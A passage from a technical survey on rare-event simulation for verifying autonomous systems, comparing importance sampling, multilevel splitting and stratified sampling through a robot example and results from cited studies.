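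The algorithm halves the factor of any command that did not occur, instead of setting it to zero, so that the command does not disappear. It does not use intermediate levels, so the first batch must contain at least a few runs that satisfy the formula. In one example, the researchers tried random factors until such a run appeared, which took at most ten batches of 1,000 runs.

That example was a chemical system with about 10¹⁵ states but only three reactions. The formulas required the count of one type of molecule to become unusually high at some point. For one formula, the researchers estimate that the method reduced the variance by a factor of about 10 million. Later rounds showed that the first set of factors did not give the very low variance it had seemed to give.

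Their second example had six groups of components that break down and are repaired. The formula described a whole group failing before everything was working again. With 40,320 states, the model was small enough for an exact calculation, and the average estimate was within 1.7 per cent of the exact value. The algorithm had mostly made repairs less likely. Jégourel and colleagues have no proof that it always converges, and they call bounding the error of such estimates an open challenge.

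Other researchers applied the method to systems with modes. In *Rare-Event Verification for Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, Zuliani, Baier and Clarke (2012) used it on models written in Simulink and its companion Stateflow, which describes mode switches. Chennetier and colleagues, whose cooling pool model appeared earlier, also use cross-entropy to adapt their sampling distribution. Blom, Bakker and Krystul (2007) had already applied importance sampling to mode switches. They combined the modes of an air traffic model into larger groups and changed the probabilities of the rare switches between groups.

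### Weights over long runs

When a tester changes the disturbance at every step, the run's weight is the product of its steps' weights. Small changes can therefore produce extreme weights. Suppose the robot's sensor error in each second follows a bell curve, and the tester shifts its mean by half a standard deviation. This has little effect in one step, but after 60 steps the typical weight is about 0.0006, although the average is still 1. The runs with the largest weights, about one in 19,000, account for half of the total weight. A sample of 10,000 runs may well contain none of these, and the estimate is then usually too low. This problem is called *weight degeneracy*.

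One remedy is to change the disturbance only when it matters. If the robot is close to a pillar for three seconds, the tester can shift the error during those seconds and leave it unchanged for the other 57. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, do this by training neural networks that take the current state and output the mean and spread of the next disturbance.

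They compared this with plain Monte Carlo and with a cross-entropy method that used the same distribution at every step. Each method had 50,000 runs per trial. The table gives the average size of the error over ten trials, as a percentage of the failure probability.

| System | Steps | Failure probability | Plain Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy | State-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | 2.0 in 100,000 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
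| Car at a pedestrian crossing | 100 | 5.9 in 100,000 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 40 | 2.2 in 100,000 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 ground avoidance | 200 | 6.6 in 100,000 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

The state-dependent method was the most accurate on every system, including the one with 200 steps. The smallest errors are hard to interpret because the reference values are themselves estimates from 10 million ordinary runs. For the pendulum, only about 196 of those runs failed, so the reference value has a relative error of about 7 per cent.

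### Neural bridge sampling

Another way to avoid extreme weights is to move from the original distribution to the ideal one in small steps. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) does this with a series of distributions that increasingly favour low margins. Each keeps the original density p(x) for violating runs and multiplies it by e^(−βr) for runs with a positive margin r. Setting β = 0 gives the original distribution, and increasing β brings it closer to the ideal one. At β = 10, for example, a margin of 0.3 reduces the density to 5 per cent of its original value.

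These reduced densities no longer integrate to 1. Their total, Z, starts at 1 and falls towards p as β increases. The method estimates the ratio between each Z and the next, and multiplies the ratios together. If h₀ and h₁ are two neighbouring densities before rescaling, then

Z₁/Z₀ = (average of √(h₁/h₀) under the first distribution) / (average of √(h₀/h₁) under the second)

The square roots keep the weights moderate, and the formula uses runs from both distributions. Finally, the method multiplies by the share of violating runs in the last distribution. It generates runs for each stage by modifying runs from the previous stage, using the gradient of the margin to find changes that lower the margin. A neural network reshapes each distribution towards a standard bell curve, which makes neighbouring distributions overlap more.

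The researchers tested the method on six problems, with 50,000 to 100,000 simulations per estimate. The errors below are root-mean-square relative errors over ten trials.

| Test system | Failure probability | Plain Monte Carlo | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic function of two variables | 0.36 in 100,000 | 109% | 7% |
| Car climbing a hill | 1.6 in 100,000 | 49% | 31% |
| Rocket 1 | 2.3 in 100,000 | 105% | 10% |
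| Rocket 2 | 24 in 100,000 | 29% | 9% |
| Racing network 1 | about 2.5 in 100,000 | 104% | 48% |
| Racing network 2 | about 0.95 in 100,000 | 98% | 35% |

Other researchers had formally verified the hill-climbing car's controller for a range of starting positions, but only when the car starts at rest. Sinha and colleagues added a small random starting speed, and the controller sometimes failed. Each rocket had to land within 15 metres of its target, in wind described by 100 random numbers.

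The two racing networks had almost the same average score, 903 and 899, but one was about 2.6 times as likely as the other to get a very low score. That ratio is uncertain because the 2 million reference runs for each network contained only about 50 and 19 such failures. The errors in the last two rows include only the variance of the estimates, not any bias.

### Missing a whole failure region

Adaptive methods use the failures they have found to decide where to sample next, so they can concentrate on one type of failure and never discover another. Suppose the robot has a shelf on its left and a pillar on its right, and violates its requirement if the error exceeds 4.75 standard deviations in either direction. The violation probability is then about 2 in a million. If the method settles on a sampling distribution centered 4.95 standard deviations to the right, it produces a precise estimate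 of 1 in a million, half the true value. A violation on the left would have a weight of more than 10¹⁵, but the chance of drawing one is less than 1 in 10²¹.

This happened with the pendulum, which can fall left or right. The cross-entropy method sampled only one direction, and its average estimate was 54 per cent too low. The ten trials agreed closely, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so repeating the analysis would not have exposed the mistake. Hansen, Wrage and colleagues likewise write in *Semantic Importance Sampling for Statistical Model Checking* that shifting the parameters of the input distribution is ineffective when the inputs that cause failure form separate regions.

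A mixture of bell curves or similar distributions can cover several failure regions, but only if the search finds them. *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2025) tests this on a problem with two random inputs and three failure regions. A threshold z controls how rare failures are, and at high values one of the regions is easy to overlook.

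The existing method uses a fixed number of components, while the new one, Safe-ICE, starts with 20 and removes unnecessary ones. Safe-ICE also begins with a heavy-tailed distribution, which produces extreme values much more often than a bell curve, and gradually replaces it with a light-tailed one. Both methods used 1,000 samples per round, and the researchers repeated each experiment 50 times. In the table, "error" is the difference between the average estimate and the reference value, and "scatter" is the standard deviation of the estimates divided by their average.

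| Method | Error at z = 3 | Scatter at z = 3 | Error at z = 4.5 | Scatter at z = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-ICE | 0.3% | 5% | 8% | 15% |
| Existing method, 3 components | 2% | 61% | 24% | 7% |
| Existing method, 6 components | 6% | 20% | 31% | 32% |

At z = 4.5, the existing method with three components had the smallest scatter across repeated estimates but was off by 24 per cent, so judging the methods by scatter alone would have favoured it over Safe-ICE. Gao and Karniadakis attribute the error to samples that missed the third region. This is consistent with the size of the error, because the region where both inputs are negative holds about 23 per cent of the failure probability. Doubling the number of components did not help, because the extra components had no samples from the missed region to learn from.

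*Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (Helal and Elvira, 2026) adds a training term that pushes the components of the mixture apart. The method also draws some training samples from a broad distribution to look for regions that the mixture does not yet cover. In one test, failures formed four separate regions with a total probability of about 1.1 in 100,000. With two components, the relative error was 51 per cent for 50 samples per training round and 38 per cent for 1,000. With four components, the errors were 3 per cent and 1 per cent. Drawing more samples does little to make up for having too few components. The researchers knew that there were four regions, but someone testing a real robot usually does not know the number.

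### Certifying a set of initial states

An upper bound can allow for violations that the sample missed, provided that the weights have a known limit. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use such a bound to check sets of initial states from which a system should meet its requirement. An engineer often computes such a set from a simplified model, so it may contain states that fail in a more accurate simulation. The method works as follows:

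1. Simulate runs from selected initial states and fit a Gaussian process to learn where failures are likely.
2. Draw a share α of the initial states from that region and the rest from the original distribution.
3. Weight each failure and calculate an upper bound on the failure probability.

Step 2 is known as *defensive* importance sampling. The new density is never less than 1 − α times the original, so no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). If Z̄ is the average weighted result and V its sample variance, then with confidence 1 − β the failure probability is at most

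Z̄ + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7 ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)(1 − α))

The last term allows for failures with large weights that the sample missed. This bound holds for a finite number of runs, whereas the usual standard error relies on the sample variance, which may be far too low.

In one test, a car had to brake behind another. The engineers' simplified model assumed that it could slow down at 8 m/s², but the test simulation allowed only 3 m/s². The failure probability was 0.00845. As the number of runs, N, increased, the gap between the new bound and this value shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, compared with 1/√N for an ordinary binomial bound. This rate cannot continue indefinitely, because V stays above zero as long as some of the sampled runs are safe, so the square-root term eventually dominates.

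The second test was a simulated drone that had to stay between two heights, a requirement the researchers wrote in STL. With a million runs, α = 0.15 and β = 10⁻⁶, the new bound was 0.0138 and the binomial bound was 0.0143, while the true probability was about 0.0137. The improvement is small, and the reported bound may be slightly too tight, because even if the method had located the failures perfectly, the formula would add about 0.0002 to the estimate, giving about 0.0139.

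DNV, which employs one of the researchers, explains in its article *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* that such a guarantee also depends on a realistic simulator and an appropriate distribution of operating conditions.

For the robot in the hall, the bound is much less useful. If the tester draws half the runs from the degraded mode and half from the original distribution, the weights are almost the same as before. With 10,000 runs and 95 per cent confidence, the usual estimate is 2.0 in 100,000, but the upper bound is about 174 in 100,000. Nearly all of that bound comes from its last term, which allows for unseen violations in the normal mode. An ordinary sample of 10,000 runs with no violations would give a bound of 30 in 100,000.

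Choosing a better α cannot reverse this. At 95 per cent confidence, the last term is always at least 8.6/N, because the limit on the weights is never below 1. Plain sampling that finds no failures gives a bound of about 3/N. The new bound can therefore improve on plain sampling when failures are common enough to appear many times in a plain sample, as they were for the car and the drone, but not when the sample would probably contain none.

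## Multilevel splitting guided by the robustness margin

*Multilevel splitting* keeps the original distribution of the disturbances, whereas importance sampling changes it. It copies the runs that have come closest to a violation and simulates new endings for them, so a very unlikely violation becomes the last of several fairly likely steps. *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers* (Jegourel, Legay and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the idea with neutrons in a radiation shield. Few neutrons pass through the whole shield, but one that has reached a certain depth has a fair chance of getting a little deeper. Multiplying the chances for successive depths gives the probability of passing through the whole shield.

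### Copying the runs closest to a violation

For an avoidance requirement, the margin of the run so far can play the part of depth, because it can only fall as the run continues. In the *adaptive* version, the algorithm chooses its own thresholds:

1. Simulate N complete runs from the original distribution, and record the margin so far at every reading.
2. Set the threshold so that a chosen number of runs, the safest ones, stay at or above it. If this threshold is zero or less, go to step 5.
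3. Discard those runs, and record the share that survives.
4. Replace each discarded run with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor, up to the first reading at which the survivor fell below the threshold. Continue the copy to the end with fresh random disturbances, then go back to step 2.
5. Multiply all the surviving shares together, then multiply the result by the share of the final runs that violate the requirement.

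The robot's run past the pillar had margins of 2.5, 0.9, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.5 metres at its five readings. With a threshold of 1 metre, a copy keeps the first two readings and the simulator regenerates the other three. The copy may pass closer to the pillar than the original or swerve away, but its final margin cannot be above 0.9 metres.

If several copies swerve away, they all finish with a margin of exactly 0.9, and such ties can distort the estimate. Suppose the algorithm is meant to discard one run in ten, but three runs share the highest margin. It has to discard all three and multiply by 0.7, because multiplying by 0.9 would make the estimate too high. If all ten runs have the same margin, none is left to copy, which is called *extinction*. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015) prove in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* that an algorithm that handles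 ties correctly gives the right probability on average, for any number of runs and any *score* (the number used to rank the runs).

The partial margin is a poor score for a requirement to reach something. A robot that must eventually reach a door has not reached it at the start, so its partial margin starts out negative. Every run is then immediately below every threshold, and copying a run is no different from starting a new one. Such a requirement needs another score, for example one that compares the remaining distance with the remaining time.

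Del Moral and Garnier (2005), in *Genealogical Particle Analysis of Rare Events*, developed a related method, the *interacting particle system*, which selects runs at fixed times instead of at thresholds. The number of copies each run gets is proportional, on average, to a weight, which for the robot could be e^(λΔ), where Δ is how far the margin has fallen since the last selection. With λ = 5 per metre, a run whose margin has fallen by 0.2 metres gets, on average, 2.7 times as many copies as one whose margin has not changed. The final estimate corrects for these weights. Between selections, the runs follow the system's true dynamics, so the user does not have to guess a good sampling distribution. Del Moral and Garnier acknowledge that their method may not be the best choice for a problem that already has a good importance sampling method. Aylwin and Pinto (2026), in *A Multilevel Interacting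 Particle System Method for the estimation of Failure Probabilities*, extend the approach to simulators with several levels of accuracy, and concentrate the computationally demanding simulations near the boundary between success and failure.

### The error over six levels

Suppose one run in ten gets from each level to the next, and there are six levels with 1,000 runs each. The probability of a violation is 0.1⁶, or 1 in a million. At a level with success probability p and n runs, the squared relative error is (1 − p)/(np), which here is 0.009. If the levels are independent, these squared errors approximately add up:

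√(6 × 0.009) ≈ 0.23

The relative error is therefore about 23 per cent. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 18.5 million runs to match it, compared with 6,000 here, of which 5,000 start partway through. Jegourel and colleagues calculate the ends of a 95 per cent confidence interval by dividing the estimate by 1 + 1.96r and by 1 − 1.96r, where r is the relative error. For an estimate of 1 in a million, the interval is 0.69 to 1.84 in a million.

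With the same 6,000 runs, the number of levels makes a large difference at first and then very little:

| Levels | Probability per level | Runs per level | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 6,000 | 1,291% |
| 2 | 0.001 | 3,000 | 82% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 2,000 | 39% |
| 6 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 23% |
| 12 | 0.32 | 500 | 23% |

The levels should also be about equally difficult. If one of six levels had a probability of 0.01 and the other five had 0.158 each, the relative error with 1,000 runs per level would rise to 35 per cent. Thresholds that a tester fixes in advance can easily be this uneven. The adaptive algorithm avoids the problem, but it has to store whole runs, which takes a lot of memory and makes the work hard to divide among processors. Jegourel and colleagues therefore suggest using the adaptive algorithm to find good thresholds, then fixing them for the main estimate. With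 fixed thresholds, each processor only has to store the current state of its runs.

The 23 per cent figure is a best case. Copied runs share their beginnings, so by the last level all 1,000 runs may descend from a few dozen of the original ones. This doesn't increase the error if every run that crosses a threshold has the same chance of reaching the next, but the error can be much larger if those chances differ widely.

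### Four traffic rules on a motorway

In *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024) tested a simulated driving system from perception to control. A car travels in the centre lane at 20 metres per second and tries to reach 30. An obstacle blocks its lane 25 metres ahead. A slow vehicle beyond the obstacle moves into the overtaking lane after 0.6 seconds, and a vehicle in the right-hand lane merges after 1 second. Each run lasts 4 seconds and is divided into 40 steps.

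All the randomness comes from errors in perception. Most simulators cannot produce sensor data realistic enough for the neural network that detects obstacles in laser scans. Innes and Ramamoorthy therefore trained a statistical model to imitate the network's errors, using 65,500 entries from a dataset of real driving. One part predicts whether the network misses a vehicle, and the other predicts how far it misjudges the position and rotation of a vehicle it detects. Both use the vehicle's position, orientation and size, and how much of it is hidden, so the predicted errors can be larger for a distant, half-hidden lorry than for a car directly ahead.

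Splitting requires the margin of every partial run. Recalculating it from the beginning at each step would waste time, so the program stores the margins of all parts of the formula and updates them with each new reading. When it copies a run, it copies the stored values too. It can find where a run crossed a threshold by looking up the stored margins.

The researchers tested four rules based on the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. The car must keep a safe distance, must not brake unnecessarily, must not obstruct the flow of traffic, and must not drive faster than traffic to its left, with some exceptions. The splitting algorithm started with 250 runs and discarded 25 at each stage. The researchers compared it with 250 plain runs and with two kinds of importance sampling. One used a fixed distribution in which the car failed to detect half of all vehicles. The other used the cross-entropy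 method to train a neural network over ten rounds of 250 runs. The table gives the average estimates as violations per 100,000 runs, with reference values from 100,000 plain runs.

| Method | Safe distance | Braking | Traffic flow | Speed relative to left lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 910 | 200 | 360 | 4.8 |
| Plain Monte Carlo | 1,200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Importance sampling, fixed | 0.0014 | 0.0028 | 0.0020 | 0 |
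| Importance sampling, cross-entropy | 0.71 | below 10⁻¹⁵ | below 10⁻¹² | 0 |
| Splitting | 880 | 150 | 470 | 35 |

Splitting gave estimates within about a third of the reference value for the first three rules, while the estimates from both kinds of importance sampling were too low by a factor of more than 1,000. With the fixed distribution, a tiny number of runs carried nearly all the weight. With the cross-entropy method, violations of the traffic-flow rule became more common from round to round while the estimated probability fell, which suggests that the method was concentrating on a few very unlikely failures. The method never found a violation of the fourth rule.

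The splitting estimate for that rule was too high, averaging 35 in 100,000, seven times the reference value. The reference value is uncertain because it rests on only about five violations in 100,000 runs, but that count is hard to reconcile with a probability above 12 in 100,000. The reported spread of 180 in 100,000 cannot be the standard deviation of the five repetitions, because the standard deviation of five non-negative numbers is at most about 2.2 times their average. The rule also caused frequent extinctions when the algorithm discarded too few or too many runs per stage.

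The comparison favours splitting in one respect, because splitting uses more simulations. If 90 per cent of runs survive each stage, splitting takes about 45 stages to reach the probability of violating the safe-distance rule. With 25 new runs per stage, that comes to about 1,400 simulations, many of them partial, compared with 250 for plain Monte Carlo. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that the varying number of simulations complicates the comparison. With 1,400 runs, plain Monte Carlo would have a relative error of about 28 per cent for this rule. Splitting would have a relative error of about 14 per cent if the stages were independent, but the reported spread is 70 per cent of the average. Plain Monte Carlo may therefore have been the better choice for the most common violation.

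### Two vehicles moving into the same lane

The distance between two vehicles can also define the levels directly. In *Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness*, Zaker, Blom and colleagues (2024) simulated two self-driving vehicles in the outer lanes of a three-lane road. Both decide to move into the free space in the middle lane. One can detect the other's intention once they are close enough, and may return to its own lane after a random reaction delay. The model is a hybrid system with modes for driving straight, changing lanes, noticing the other vehicle, turning back and colliding.

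Each vehicle has six nested ellipses around it, the largest twice the size of the smallest. A run reaches a level when the corresponding ellipses of the two vehicles touch, and contact between the smallest ones counts as a collision. The researchers used 100 runs per level, filling each new population with copies of the runs that had reached the previous level, divided as evenly as possible. If 30 runs reached a level, for example, each would get three places in the next population, and ten of them would get a fourth. They repeated the procedure 100 times for each size of the area within which the vehicles can detect each other. The table gives that size relative to the smallest ellipse.

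| Size of detection area | Collisions per 100,000, splitting | Collisions per 100,000, plain Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5825 | 19 | 18 |
| 1.6275 | 8.6 | 7.9 |
| 1.6725 | 0.76 | 0 |
| 1.7000 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 1.7375 | 0.054 | 0 |

Enlarging the detection area by 10 per cent reduced the estimated risk by a factor of about 350. The two methods agree well in the first two rows, but the third is puzzling because the plain runs produced no collisions. An estimate of 7.9 in 100,000 corresponds to 79 collisions in a million runs, so the plain estimates probably came from a million runs each. If the splitting estimate in the third row is right, a million runs should have produced seven or eight collisions, and the chance of seeing none is about 1 in 2,000. Either Zaker and colleagues used fewer plain runs there, or the splitting estimate is too high.

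Distance is a natural score in this scenario because both vehicles try to make the dangerous lane change in every run but rarely close the last few metres between them.

### Changing the noise instead of the ending

Copying a run up to a threshold requires a simulator that can save its state and continue from there. *Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis* (Scher, Sadraddini and colleagues, 2023) instead samples whole sequences of random disturbances using *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, which generates each new sample by modifying the previous one. The chain starts from a sequence that makes the robot violate its STL formula and moves to other sequences that also violate it. The aim is to calculate the violation probability and give engineers a varied set of failures to study.

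One of their example formulas requires a robot to stay out of a square around an obstacle for 100 steps and to come within 0.1 metres of the origin during the last ten. The method can handle both parts of such a formula because it uses the margin of complete runs. The researchers first developed it for linear systems with bell-curve noise, where they prove bounds on the relative error. They then extended it to nonlinear systems and to simulators whose inner workings are hidden. They also use the samples to adjust a robot's controller or planned path to make violations less likely.

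The method requires a known noise distribution that does not depend on the robot's state. In the motorway study, however, the perception errors depend on the state because a hidden vehicle is harder to detect. A tester could still use the method by treating a fixed list of random numbers as the noise and calculating the perception errors from those numbers and the current state.

### Splitting on a graphics processor

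*SENTIL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) presents an open-source tool that monitors STL formulas and estimates the probability that a system satisfies them. It uses plain Monte Carlo on ordinary processors and adaptive splitting on a graphics processor for probabilities below about 1 in a million. Graphics processors suit splitting because they can continue thousands of copied runs at once. The developers reduced the memory needed for the stored states from 18 to 2.4 gigabytes.

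In a collision-avoidance test with a failure probability of 1 in 10 million, splitting took 8.3 seconds and plain Monte Carlo took 4,200 seconds, a speed-up of 506 times. Splitting ran on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor and plain Monte Carlo on an ordinary processor, so the speed-up reflects both the algorithm and the hardware. The comparison also covers only time, so it does not show whether the two estimates were equally precise. Quansah and Bonnah also state that the tool can resolve probabilities as low as 2 in a million with 54 levels, which would mean that about 78 per cent of runs survive each level. That probability is 20 times as high as the one in the speed test, and they do not explain the difference.

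### When distance is the wrong score

According to Jegourel and colleagues, an ideal score ranks one partial run above another exactly when the first is more likely to end in the rare event. When the rare event is a violation, this means ranking runs by the committor function. The score only has to separate runs that have violated the formula from runs that have not. The robustness margin does this, but it ignores the mode, so it can rank a degraded run as safer than a normal one that is closer to an obstacle.

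In the simplest model of the hall, where each run keeps the mode it starts in, the chance that the first population of 1,000 runs contains only normal ones is 0.9999^1,000, or 90 per cent. Splitting then works as intended within the normal mode and gives an estimate of about 1 in a million. The true probability is 21 in a million, but the calculated relative error could be as low as 23 per cent.

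In the other 10 per cent of cases, the population almost always contains exactly one degraded run, so degraded runs make up 1 in 1,000 of the population instead of 1 in 10,000. That run usually has a low margin, so it survives the first thresholds and its copies gradually replace the other runs. The estimate in these cases averages about 210 in a million, ten times the true value. Bréhier and colleagues proved that the estimates average out to the true value over many repetitions, but a single estimate is nearly always far too low or far too high.

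Bréhier and colleagues discuss a similar effect, called *apparent bias*. In some of their experiments, the confidence intervals from different scores overlapped only after the researchers had repeated the algorithm enough times. Since every score gives the correct average in the long run, they suggest comparing results from several scores as a check. This check is weaker for the robot, because every score starts from the same kind of population. If a tester ran the algorithm ten times with each of two scores, there would be a 14 per cent chance that none of the 20 first populations contained a degraded run, and both scores would then give the same wrong answer.

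A larger first population reduces the error but removes most of the benefit of splitting. To reduce the overall relative error to 10 per cent, the first population would have to contain about 90 degraded runs, which takes about 900,000 runs in total, compared with 4.8 million for plain Monte Carlo.

Adding the mode to the score does not solve the problem either, because splitting can only copy runs that already exist. If the first level were "localisation is degraded", 90 per cent of populations would go extinct there. Splitting also did worse than plain Monte Carlo in the dam example, where the score included broken valves.

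Splitting can reach a rare mode if the system approaches the switch gradually. Suppose the quality of the laser match declines during the run and localisation fails when it falls below 0.6. If one run in ten falls below 0.9, one in ten of those falls below 0.8, and so on, four levels lead to the degraded mode. With 1,000 runs per level, the tester could estimate the probability of entering the mode with a relative error of about 19 per cent. If the laser breaks suddenly, there are no intermediate levels to split on, and the tester needs a method that acts on the mode itself, such as Goswami and Le Gland's, which tracks the probability of each mode instead of sampling it.

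### Scores that include timers

Some failures are rare because they require several events to happen in an unlikely order or at unlikely times. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system with mains power and a backup battery. The battery lasts between 9.8 and 12 time units, and replacing it takes up to 0.1. The system fails if the mains supply fails during a replacement. The mains supply lasts at most 20 units but always outlasts the first replacement. On the shortest path to system failure, the mains supply therefore fails during the second replacement, which cannot begin before time 19.6.

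The simulator draws these lifetimes in advance and stores them as timers. The run can fail by the shortest path if the simulator draws 19.9 for the mains supply, but not if it draws 18. A score based only on which components are working gives both runs the same value until one of them is about to fail.

Dengler and colleagues calculate a better score by searching backwards from the failure, one event at a time, for the timer values that could lead to it. For example, just before the mains supply fails, its remaining time must be no longer than the remaining replacement time, which means at most 0.1. Three events further back, the mains supply must have at least 9.8 more time units left than the battery, because another complete battery life has to fit in between. A state's score depends on the smallest number of events that could lead from it to a failure, given the current timers.

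They tested the method on a system with four components that must fail in a particular order within 1,248 time units for the system to fail. The quickest path to failure takes ten events. They estimated the failure probability at 5.2 in 10 million from 318 million plain runs, which took 30 hours. They then gave each method 30 minutes. The table gives probabilities per 10 million, and "steps" is the number of events the backward search covered.

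| Method | Estimate | 95% interval | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 1.8 | ± 3.6 | 5,400,000 |
| Splitting without timers | 7.1 | ± 7.0 | 321,000 |
| Splitting with timers, 6 steps | 5.2 | ± 2.0 | 333,000 |
| Splitting with timers, 10 steps | 4.3 | ± 1.4 | 335,000 |
| Splitting with timers, 18 steps | 5.3 | ± 1.8 | 227,000 |
| Splitting with timers, 22 steps | 11 | ± 4.6 | 152,000 |

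The plain Monte Carlo estimate comes from a single failure, and the method would have needed more than nine hours to match the precision of the ten-step search. Searching further back made the results worse because it added levels unrelated to this failure and slowed the simulation. With 22 steps, the interval no longer contained the reference value. In a second test with only 50,000 runs per method, plain Monte Carlo and splitting without timers found no failures, while every version with timers found some.

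Dengler and colleagues point out that their system is small, contains only uniform distributions and was designed to show the benefit of timers. Uniform distributions have firm limits, which allow the backward search to rule out many timer values. There are no such limits if the robot's localisation can fail at any moment at a constant rate. The simulator could still draw the failure time in advance, and a score that used this time could pick out a run that will lose localisation at 20 seconds before the failure happens. But with a failure probability of 1 in a million per second, only about 6 per cent of populations of 1,000 normal runs would contain one that loses localisation within the 60 seconds.

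## Estimating each mode separately

A simulator that can start a run with localisation already degraded doesn't have to wait for the one crossing in 10,000 where this happens. The tester can simulate a fixed number of runs in each mode, estimate the violation probability within each, and combine the results:

p̂ = π₁p̂₁ + π₂p̂₂ + …

Here p̂ₘ is the share of violations among the nₘ runs in mode m, and πₘ is again the visit probability, which this calculation takes as known. Statisticians call the method *stratified sampling*. The samples are independent, so their variances add up:

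Var(p̂) = the sum over all modes of πₘ² pₘ(1 − pₘ)/nₘ

In the hall, 1,000 degraded runs would contain about 200 violations. The estimated violation probability in that mode is 0.20, with a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8/1,000), or 0.013. Multiplying by the visit probability of 1 in 10,000 gives a contribution of 2.0 in 100,000, with a standard error of about 6 per cent. Ordinary simulation would take 10 million crossings to collect as many degraded runs.

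### How many runs each mode needs

For a fixed total number of runs, the variance is smallest when nₘ is proportional to

πₘ √(pₘ(1 − pₘ))

If runs take longer in some modes than in others, the tester divides this by the square root of the time per run. For the robot, the formula gives 0.00004 for the degraded mode and 0.001 for the normal mode, so only about 4 per cent of the runs should be in the degraded mode, even though it causes 95 per cent of the violations. With this allocation, about 245,000 runs give a relative error of 10 per cent, compared with 4.8 million for plain Monte Carlo.

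Nearly all of the saving comes from simulating more degraded runs than would occur naturally. If the tester fixed the number of runs in each mode at its natural share, the variance would be only 19 per cent lower than with plain Monte Carlo.

The best allocation depends on the violation probabilities being estimated, so the tester usually has to get rough values from a small pilot sample. No pilot of reasonable size can provide one for the normal mode, because even the 236,000 normal runs in the full sample have a 79 per cent chance of containing no violation. If they contain none, the estimate is 2.0 in 100,000 and, as with importance sampling, the tester cannot tell from the sample how much of the violation probability is missing.

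### The normal mode becomes the bottleneck

If the tester simulates 100,000 normal runs and sees no violations, the violation probability in the normal mode could still be as high as 3 in 100,000 at 95 per cent confidence, which is more than the robot's true total. To bound the total, the tester can calculate a 97.5 per cent upper bound for each mode and add them, weighted by the visit probabilities. With 200 violations in the 1,000 degraded runs, the bound on the total is about 6 in 100,000, nearly three times the true value, and most of it comes from the normal mode.

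Lowering the normal mode's bound to 1 in a million takes 3 million runs without a violation. The robot has only a 5 per cent chance of avoiding a violation in all of them, because its true violation probability in that mode is 1 in a million. On average, 3 million runs produce three violations, which would give a bound of 2.6 in a million.

Fixing the number of runs in advance is safer than adding runs until the bound is low enough, because the warning by Budde and colleagues about stopping rules applies here too. Wang, Zarei and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Verification of Hyperproperties for Cyber-Physical Systems*, do use a stopping rule of this kind for models that include hybrid systems. They draw runs until a Clopper-Pearson bound shows whether a probability is above or below a threshold, and they state that the error rate stays within the chosen limit.

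Separating the modes also lets the tester use a different method in each. Plain simulation is enough in the degraded mode, where one run in five violates the requirement. In the normal mode, splitting with six levels of 1,000 runs had a relative error of 23 per cent at best. Combining that estimate with one from 1,000 degraded runs gives the total probability of a violation to within about 6 per cent. This takes 7,000 runs, while plain Monte Carlo would need about 13 million for the same accuracy.

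The tester can divide a mode further by the values of its random inputs. In the simulation of an airliner with a faulty altitude reading, Romani de Oliveira and Musiak consider two such inputs, the altitude error and the pilot's reaction time. An optimisation algorithm divides the possible combinations of their values into rectangles and searches for those where the aircraft hits the ground. Both inputs have known distributions, so the program can calculate the probability of each rectangle instead of drawing random values.

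### Switches during a run

If localisation can also fail during the crossing, the tester can treat such runs as a third group. In the earlier model with a failure probability of 1 in a million per second, the groups are:

| Localisation | Visit probability | Violation probability given the visit | Contribution per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded from the start | 0.0001 | 0.199 | 1.99 |
| Fails during the crossing | 0.00006 | 0.10 | 0.61 |
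| Normal throughout | 0.99984 | 0.000001 | 0.10 |

For the middle group, the simulator picks one of the 60 seconds at random and makes localisation fail in that second. This works because a failure is almost equally likely in every second. The contributions add up to 2.7 in 100,000, which matches the exact calculation.

With more modes, the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of switches. A system with five modes can follow 5 × 4⁶ = 20,480 different sequences with six switches, and simulating each 1,000 times would take about 20 million runs. Sequences with several rare switches may not need simulation. If two independent faults each occur in 6 of 100,000 crossings, both occur in about 4 crossings in a billion. The tester can count every such crossing as a violation and raise the total by only about 0.01 per cent. This shortcut doesn't work for common switches, such as stopping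 for a pedestrian and driving on, which are better left to chance within each group.

A degraded run also has to start in a realistic state. Suppose the hall is crowded a third of the time, and a degraded run violates the requirement with probability 0.4 in a crowd and 0.1 otherwise. Suppose also that crowds block the laser, so nine in ten localisation failures happen in a crowd. The correct violation probability is then 0.37, but a tester who starts degraded runs at random times will get 0.2 on average. More runs would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it. If the simulator models the cause of the localisation failures, the tester can avoid the error by saving the states in which localisation fails and starting the degraded runs from them.

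### Keeping every mode in the population

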